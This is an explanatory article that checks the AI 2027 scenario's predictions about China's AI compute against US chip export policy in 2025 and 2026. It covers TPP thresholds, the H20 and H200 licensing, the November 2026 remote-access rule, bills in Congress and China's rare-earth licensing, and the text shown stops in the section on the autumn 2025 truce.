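# AI 2027's predictions about China and US chip export controls, checked against 2025 and 2026

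## What AI 2027 predicted about China and chips

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which artificial intelligence overtakes people at every kind of task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it as a forecast on 3 April 2025, with numbers wherever possible so that readers could check it later. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked out the content with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote it as a story. Their organization is the AI Futures Project.

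The story follows two invented companies. OpenBrain represents whichever US company leads the field, and DeepCent represents its strongest Chinese rival. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. China's position in the race affects much of the plot. In October 2027, a committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using a system that its own safety researchers distrust. A main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind; a two-year lead would have given the committee time to stop.

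*AI 2027* treats its forecast through the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, as more reliable than the later part. From 2027, AI systems in the scenario speed up AI research itself, and *AI 2027* says events could then run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project updated the web version to say that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

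### The chip controls of April 2025

When the scenario appeared, the United States had been restricting China's access to AI chips for two and a half years. The restrictions began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its October 2022 rule required exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in China, and it also covered computers containing those chips and certain chipmaking equipment.

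BIS revised the chip test a year later in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept the licence requirement for all of China, as the National Law Review (2023) reported, but stopped using interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which chips pass data to one another) to identify restricted chips. It also replaced its older measure of speed with total processing performance (TPP), which the law firm Baker McKenzie welcomed as a clear and objective criterion.

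A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. From late 2023, the controls covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a little under a third of the H100's.

Buyers could easily have evaded a limit on speed alone by combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP as low as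 1,600 if their density was between 3.2 and 5.92. BIS wanted this tier to catch slower chips that were still useful for training AI with military applications.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explained that it extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The rule also placed new controls on the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. For countries that were not US allies, Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* records a cap of 50,000 AI chips per country, not counting purchases by data-center operators that BIS had approved. Exporters had a 120-day grace period, so on 3 April nobody had to comply yet. In May the Commerce Department announced that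 it would rescind the rule.

### What should have happened by the end of 2026

The scenario's figures for computing power come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of its authors. *Compute Forecast* adds up different chips by converting each into H100-equivalents (H100e), calculated as the chip's TPP divided by the H100's 15,800. It counts only "AI-relevant" compute, meaning chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. These thresholds are just below Nvidia's A100, the best chip of 2021. TPP is a good guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but only a proxy for how fast it can run a finished one, which often depends on the speed of the chip's memory.

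The chapter on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", holds most of the claims about China.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Several public models, including an open-weight one, match or exceed Agent-0 |
| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, or 3M H100e |
| Mid-2026 | Chinese-made chips are about three years behind the US-Taiwanese frontier |
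| Mid-2026 | DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models |
| Mid-2026 | China's leader sets the nationalization of AI research in motion |
| Mid-2026 | China creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear plant |
| Mid-2026 | Almost 50% of Chinese compute works for a collective under DeepCent |
| Mid-2026 | Over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ |
| End of 2026 | Members of the collective share model weights and split tasks between data centers; over 90% of new chips go to the CDZ |

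An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AI 2027 does not say that the open-weight model matching Agent-0 is Chinese. In the scenario, OpenBrain trained Agent-0 with 10^27 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), fifty times the figure AI 2027 gives for GPT-4.

The six-month lag is harder to pin down because AI 2027 measures it against OpenBrain's "best" models, whether or not they have been released. A footnote gives the example of DeepSeek, a real Chinese company, which released R1 in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released the roughly comparable o1. AI 2027 judged the true gap to be wider than a month, since OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 internally for some time before. Comparing release dates will therefore tend to understate the lag that AI 2027 describes. Six months is also not a large lag within the scenario,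 where OpenBrain's US competitors trail it by three to nine months.

In AI 2027, nationalization happens in stages. At first the companies share only ideas while they finish their own projects. Over a year the best researchers join the collective, and many move into secure housing at the CDZ. By mid-2026 the CDZ has enough electricity for the largest single computing cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to use it. Half of China's compute stays outside the collective, either running recommendation systems for shops and social networks or scattered across many small clusters. Some members of the Communist Party discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from, and Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights.

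In AI 2027, the US controls stay in force throughout this period, but chips still get through to China. Dean expected "poorly enforced" controls and substantial smuggling, and thought the share of world compute held by China's four big internet companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) would fall only from 9% to 8% by 2027.

### From 1.5M to 3M H100e in a year

In a footnote to its mid-2026 chapter, AI 2027 explains how China doubles its compute in the twelve months from mid-2025. It gives the number of chips and the total H100e for each source of supply. In the table below, the second-to-last column divides the total H100e by the number of chips, and the last column multiplies the result by the H100's TPP.

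| Source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip | TPP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 | 118,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs, made for China | 2M | 800,000 | 0.4 | 6,320 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1M | 250,000 | 0.25 | 3,950 |

The three sources add up to exactly 1.5M H100e, so AI 2027 assumes that China retires no chips during the year. More than half of the increase comes from Huawei. Smuggled chips are 2% of the units but 30% of the computing power.

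The value of 7.5 H100e for a GB300 looks too high. Dean's supplement puts the B200, an Nvidia chip of the same Blackwell generation, at 2.5 H100e and projects only 6 for the next generation, Rubin. Even if the footnote's unit is a package of two processors, each would have to be 50% faster than a B200 to reach 7.5. At the B200's speed, a two-processor unit would equal 5 H100e, and the smuggled chips would add 300,000 H100e instead of 450,000. With one processor per unit, they would add 150,000.

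The Huawei figure may instead be too low. AI 2027 links its estimate to an article whose headline figure for the 910C is 60% of an H100's performance at inference, which means running a finished model. At 0.6 per chip, the 2M chips would add 1.2M H100e. However, TPP is not best suited to measuring inference performance, and a lower number for training is defensible.

The legal imports' average TPP of 3,950 is just below the 4,000 that Dean's own definition requires. No chip outside the controls could meet both of his thresholds, because any chip with a density of 4 and a TPP of 4,000 fell at least into the lower tier that BIS had controlled since 2023. Strictly applied, the definition would exclude all the legal imports and leave China with 2.75M H100e. The corrections are of similar size and partly cancel, so 3M remains a fair statement of what AI 2027 predicted, though it could be off by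 a few hundred thousand.

The supplement's figure of 3M H100e for China in mid-2026 is slightly below the text's "about 12%" of the world's stock, but the two do not contradict each other. Dean projects that the world's stock will grow from 18M H100e at the end of 2025 to 40M at the end of 2026. That implies about 27M in mid-2026 if growth is exponential and 29M if it is linear, so China's share would be 10 or 11%. China would need 3.2M to 3.5M to hold 12%. It falls short because its stock doubles over the year while the world's grows 2.25 times. The numbers fit better for mid-2025, when China's 1.5M is almost exactly 12% of the 12.4M that exponential growth implies.

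### Three figures for China's share

The authors' texts also give 13%, 14% and 15%, and these count different things.

Dean estimates China's share of the world's AI-relevant compute from who owned it at the end of 2024. China's four big internet companies owned 9%, and all owners outside both the United States and that group owned another 9%. He assigns half of the second 9% to Chinese users, because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rented it or smuggled the chips onward. That puts China's share by use at about 14%. He projects 13% for the end of 2027 and expects China to devote 90% of that to developing AGI, or 12% of the world's compute. His summary also gives 12% as China's overall share, which he expects to stay roughly constant.

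The 15% figure comes from *Why America Wins*, an AI Futures Project essay responding to readers who thought the scenario underrated China. It is China's share of the advanced chips suitable for AI development in 2024, when the United States had about 75% and the rest of the world 10%. The essay predicts that these shares will hold through 2027, counting chips smuggled into China or made there.

The choice matters most for checking the forecast when Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The footnote's 3M refers to chips "in China", so it can be checked against an estimate of chips inside the country. Dean's 13% includes rented chips and can only be checked against an estimate that also includes them.

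### Why the authors expected a small US lead

*Why America Wins* also explains the lag. Its central claim is that an AI project's strength depends on how much compute that project has, so a country's total compute matters only to the extent that the country concentrates it.

The United States leads China five to one in total AI compute. Taiwan's TSMC makes the best chips with equipment from America and its allies, so Washington can influence who buys them. The AI Futures Project estimated that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that in 2025 they were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. It found no reason in this to expect the gap to close by 2027.

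China can narrow the US lead in compute by pooling its own. US compute is spread across many rival companies. Google has about 15% of the world's total, not all of it used for AI, and OpenAI has 5 to 10%. DeepSeek has barely 1%. In the scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and starts pooling it in 2026, bringing 10 percentage points into one national project, while the leading US company grows to 15 or 20%. The US as a whole has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's national project. On this basis, the essay predicts that China will lag by three to six months through 2028.

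The essay gives no formula for converting a ratio of compute into a lag in months, but Dean's numbers allow a rough estimate. He expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year. A project with half to two-thirds of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, would need four to seven months to reach the leader's present level. The essay's range is therefore plausible for 2027, once the pooling is complete.

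The same calculation gives a longer lag for mid-2026. Half of China's 3M H100e is 1.5M, while Dean allots the leading company an average of 4M for 2026, and making up that difference would take nearly ten months. The scenario puts DeepCent only six months behind. Compute alone does not get DeepCent that close, so the essay's other explanation, that ideas leak, must be part of why the gap is so small. According to the essay, all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other because they learn from one another's papers and products, hire one another's researchers and sometimes steal.

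The AI Futures Project argued that domestic chips would come too late to end China's shortage. Huawei could design chips almost as good as the H100 but still relied on TSMC for wafers, while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had lower yields and worse performance. The group expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls badly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. It also argued that China's abundant electricity would not help much without enough chips to use it.

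The essay gives the most attention to the objection that China has more talent. China graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, and better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. The essay replies that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model of AI progress, a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times. By that model, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference. But the model was built to estimate the speed of progress once AI systems do the research, so this answer is less reliable for ordinary human teams in 2026.

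The AI Futures Project called its assumptions conservative because they favor China. It assumed that the United States enforces its controls poorly and hardly concentrates its compute, while China quickly concentrates nearly all of its own. Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead. But the project also assumed that the United States would keep or tighten the controls. Selling China better chips would tend to narrow that lead, and the essay does not analyze that case.

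### Claims for 2027

It is too early to check the predictions for 2027. In the largest, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model, in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers, copy about 4% of the model from each, and have all the weights in under two hours. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little serious damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

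The attacks fail partly because 40% of China's compute is now in the CDZ, cut off from outside networks. A note by the AI Futures Project estimates this share at 2M H100e drawing 2 gigawatts, which implies 5M H100e for the whole country. That is somewhat more than the CDZ would have under the scenario's own rule for allocating new chips. China had 3M H100e in mid-2026 and would have gained 2M since. Sending 80% of the new compute to the CDZ would give it 1.6M, and even 90% would give it only 1.8M. By August the CDZ holds 60% of Chinese compute, or 5M H100e.

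In AI 2027, the United States tightens its chip export restrictions in August 2027, as the White House comes to believe that AI systems are driving their own improvement. China then has 10% of the world's compute, while US companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, Washington tightens the controls again in December and requires every chip to carry tamper-resistant hardware that can report its location. By then, China is already preparing to invade Taiwan.

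DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months in mid-2026 and by two months in August 2027. The gap is three months in November if OpenBrain keeps racing, but DeepCent catches up by December if OpenBrain slows down. Two months is less than the three to six that *Why America Wins* gives for the same period. The gap narrows more because of stolen weights than because of Chinese chips or research. Without the theft in early 2027, the scenario gives no reason for DeepCent to come within two months while OpenBrain is still racing.

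## US chip policy from the H20 ban to the remote-access rule

AI 2027's forecast for China's compute assumes that US chip policy stays roughly as it was in early April 2025, with controls in place but poorly enforced. It also assumes that China legally imports about a million weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, in the year from mid-2025. That was a reasonable guess at the time. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that China had legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips in 2024. Most were H20s or H800s, an earlier chip that Nvidia had also slowed down for the Chinese market.

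The assumption about the H20 failed within the month.

### The H20 and the Diffusion Rule in 2025

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send the H20 to China, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the 2023 limits on processing speed and density. Those limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip fetches data from its memory. In the Hudson Institute's *AI American Dream*, David Feith pointed out that the H20's high bandwidth made it useful for running AI models on a large scale. The government also blocked AMD's equivalent chip. Nvidia put the cost of the new restrictions at $5.5 billion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

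In May the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule shortly before companies had to comply with it. Mondaq reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply it. The rule had sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 favored countries could have received chips in those countries without individual licences, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could have received almost none. Buyers everywhere else would have needed a licence, approved status or an exemption.

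After the US dropped the rule, older controls still required a licence for advanced chips going to China, to most of the Middle East, and to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever it operated.

BIS published three other documents at the same time. The first was guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. In the second, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, because Huawei and its manufacturers had probably used US technology without the necessary licences. The third was a policy statement on data centers that train models for Chinese companies. Supplying chips to such a data center could break existing rules if the supplier knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq interpreted the statement to mean that training models for Chinese companies was not a violation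 in itself, but that a supplier should treat it as a warning sign and look more closely at the customer. Renting chips abroad for ordinary commercial models therefore seemed to remain legal, and that did not change for another eighteen months.

In July, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under those licences. The White House's AI Action Plan, also from July, called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, and Feith complained that policy on advanced chips had become "less clear". Unlike before the ban, Nvidia still needed a licence to export the H20 to China. *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), noted in late October that the government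 had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities.

### H200s for approved buyers

Nvidia also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, its leading generation of chips in 2025. The proposed B30A would have had half the speed of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, so two B30As would have roughly matched one B300 for the same price. IFP calculated that the B30A would be more than twelve times as powerful as the H20. Trump ruled out Blackwell sales in November. In December he said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers.

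The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e. By Dean's figures, its memory is about a third faster, which helps when running trained models. AI 2027 assumed the average legal import would be worth only 0.25 H100e. At that rate, 250,000 H200s would give China as much compute as all the legal imports it predicted for a year.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It would now judge them case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The text in the Federal Register and the summary by Financial Express (2026) give the main terms:

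- Chinese orders must not reduce the supply for US customers, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the amount that goes to customers in the United States for use there.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
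- A third party must test the chips in the United States, checking their performance and security, before they leave for China.
- H200s that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% tariff.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to pass through US territory on their way to China so that the government can legally collect its 25% tariff. The 50% limit on exports varies with how many of the same chip Americans buy. IFP argued in a second study that the quantity of exports would also depend on how officials judged whether a Chinese order took chips away from US customers.

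By late February 2026, Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s but had earned nothing from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. They could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or through intermediaries. If that limit applied to each company, the approvals covered 750,000 H100e, three times what AI 2027 expected from legal imports in a year. Nvidia had not delivered any, partly because the Chinese government had discouraged the companies from buying.

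Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers was still near zero in August, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* noted. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. That was 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion, and Nvidia did not say how much of it came from H200s. Financial Express repeated a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That quarter's sales cannot include all of them, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

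On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The US government had not withdrawn its permission. A week later, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described a limited case-by-case route for weaker chips going to China and a presumption of denial for everything else.

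In the twelve months that AI 2027's estimate covers, Chinese companies could legally buy H20s in limited quantities and received few or no H200s. A million legal imports looks too high for that period. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that the research firm IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, but that total includes the months before the April ban, so it doesn't show whether a million is too high.

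### Do sales of older chips slow Chinese chipmaking?

Kessler defended the January rule by saying that H200 sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that if American companies cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a home market without its strongest competitor. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article mostly sympathetic to tighter controls, called this the strongest argument against them, because Huawei could use the protected market to expand production and improve its chips.

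Huawei's sales give the argument some support. The company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. Nvidia would presumably have earned some of that revenue if both governments had let it compete freely.

Critics reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, as the limit on Huawei's production. It estimated that even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200s sold in China add to the supply of its Ascend chips instead of replacing them, and Chinese companies end up with both.

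The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested this with production figures that were deliberately generous to Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and would fall to 2% by 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. The 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate, but IDC later put Huawei's shipments for the year at around 812,000. The conclusion still holds, since the calculation had already assumed about that many.

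This is a good answer for 2026 and a weaker one for the 2030s, because the memory shortage could ease and a company with $12 billion in revenue can pay for a lot of research in the meantime. But Nvidia's argument that US sales would take business from Huawei depends on Beijing letting the chips in, and Beijing has restricted H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers. Huawei would therefore have had considerable protection in its home market whatever Washington decided.

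The other objection concerns the buyers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200s would help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute and train frontier models in the short term, without achieving the policy's stated purpose. Kessler answered that the conditions attached to the licences would protect national security. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described such conditions as nearly impossible to verify. Once the chips are in China, someone can move them or give others access without the exporter knowing. US exporters also cannot make a Chinese cloud company screen its customers, or see what anyone is using the chips for. The January rule's testing requirement does not help with this, because the chips are tested before they leave the United States.

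These disputes had little practical effect while Nvidia was delivering almost nothing to China. Chinese companies had a larger source of Nvidia chips outside the country, and the US government turned its attention to that source in November 2026.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent the best chips when they could not buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reported that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced US AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers. Dean's estimate of China's compute had already accounted for such rentals because it measured compute by use.

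On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented on them. This one took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this unusual statement as a sign that the departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

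A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

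The threshold equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP per chip. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's slightly lower figure of 750. WilmerHale called the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence.

It is certainly low for training. If training achieves 40% of a chip's maximum speed, as Dean assumes, 760 H100s would take about two years to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations that AI 2027 gives for GPT-4. Training Agent-0, which requires fifty times as many operations, would take about a century. A Chinese company could still use 760 H100s to run models or do small experiments.

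BIS counts the chips in linked data centers together if the sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest.

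The rule also covers indirect access. According to Katten, it counts compute that a data center rents to a company in an unrestricted country if that company trains models for a Chinese client. Exporters must therefore find out who a data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

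**Chips already abroad.** National Law Review (2026) noted that the rule can apply to chips after delivery. If a data center in Europe bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires its permission. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The rule does not exempt data centers that American companies operate.

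**The 90-day transition.** Data centers that already provided this much compute to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case, so how much the rule reduces Chinese companies' access will depend on how many licences BIS grants. The rule could not have affected the compute that China had in mid-2026.

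The licence requirement does not apply to compute that a data center provides only for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content, as on online shops and social networks. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates any new text, images, video or software does not qualify. Katten found that this exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The firm advised clients to confirm that the exemption exists before relying on it.

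Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips reach prohibited users. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the products, quantities and parties involved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies.

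The rule also tightens controls on chips that Chinese companies design and order from foreign factories. BIS presumes that the most advanced logic chips are for data centers, and therefore controlled, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. For designers from China and several other countries, BIS has removed two of the ways to show this. These designers generally need BIS's approval or authorization before a factory can treat their chips as exempt.

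The rule also formally ends the Diffusion Rule, which had stayed in the regulations unenforced for a year and a half. BIS removed the three country tiers and the control on model weights but kept the provision that extends US authority to certain advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, BIS had for years told cloud companies that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access to AI chips, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale inferred that BIS had thought a new law was necessary, and doubted whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

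BIS reasons that it controls the use of the chips, and that letting a Chinese company use a restricted chip in Malaysia has the same effect as selling the company one. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The reasoning works best for new shipments, where a supplier exports a physical object and knows what it is for. It is harder to apply to chips that have been in a foreign data center for years and that nobody is moving or selling. WilmerHale noted that the rule tells such data centers to get a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify what they would violate by not getting one. BIS mentions "future export restrictions" as the penalty, which suggests that it expects to enforce this part mainly by cutting off the data centers' supply of new chips.

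BIS also says some of these rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have required a license to export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this includes any data center where a restricted company uses more than half the compute, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review objected that the 2023 text never expressly said that renting counted. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Those claims are also hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2025 policy statement, which warned about training models for Chinese companies only where there was a known link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

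If BIS is right, many data centers in Southeast Asia had been breaking US law since 2023, and AI 2027's phrase "poorly enforced" is accurate. If the agency's critics are right, Chinese companies were using a gap in the rules, though they had the same chips either way.

### Bills in Congress

The Commerce Department can allow or block advanced chip exports without approval from Congress, so it was able to ban the H20, permit it again and approve the H200 within nine months. In early December 2026, Congress was close to limiting this authority.

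| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, lets Congress block export licences, and limits Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Directs the government to negotiate limits on chipmaking tools with allies, then to impose controls beyond US borders |
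| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department explicit authority over renting chips remotely |

The first three came close to passing on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add them to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that this was the last approval they needed to go into the final text. Negotiators had changed little except in the MATCH Act. The original version would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new one would require them to get US permission first. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

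A similar attempt, the GAIN AI Act, had failed a year earlier. It would have given US customers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop it from the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia had less influence in 2026. On 1 December, Huang conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, but said it had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

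Nvidia had also begun to give way on location tracking, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-location software, so that the government could audit them. In AI 2027, location tracking becomes compulsory only in December 2027, and in only one of the two endings.

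The Blackwell ban would mostly write Trump's existing policy into law, since he had already refused to sell those chips to China. It would not cover the H200, which is a generation older, but Congress could block individual licences for it. A future president would also find it harder to trade chips for concessions from Beijing.

Trump could veto the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that a veto was unlikely because the president wanted the bill's military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Republican leaders also have a reason to finish the bill before the end of the year, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could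 then write stricter terms.

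## Chips, rare earths and Taiwan in US–China bargaining

AI 2027 treats chips as a matter of national security in an arms race between the United States and China. In its chapters on 2026, China looks for ways around the US export controls and some Communist Party members consider using force against Taiwan, but nobody tries to negotiate an end to the controls. In 2025 and 2026 the Chinese government did try, and it had leverage because American industry depends on Chinese minerals.

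### Rare-earth licences as leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used to make the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

China's use of minerals against the United States began with a dispute over chips. In December 2024, it restricted US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defense systems. Most observers saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

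A licence requirement is more flexible than a ban. The exporter applies to China's Commerce Ministry, naming the buyer and the intended use, and officials can approve, delay or refuse the sale. This lets them put pressure on one industry or country without changing the published rules. BIS also used a licence requirement when it limited sales of H20 chips.

China broadened the system in October 2025 with rules that closely resembled American ones. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. The ministry also said it would review rare earth exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. If fully enforced, the rules would have given Beijing some control over the supply chain for Nvidia's processors.

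### The truce of autumn 2025

The October rules followed what exporters call the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on 29 September. It extended the restrictions of the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary escaped the restrictions if it was a separate legal entity and not on the list itself. The new rule covered any foreign company that listed companies owned by 50% or more. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which BIS would add together.

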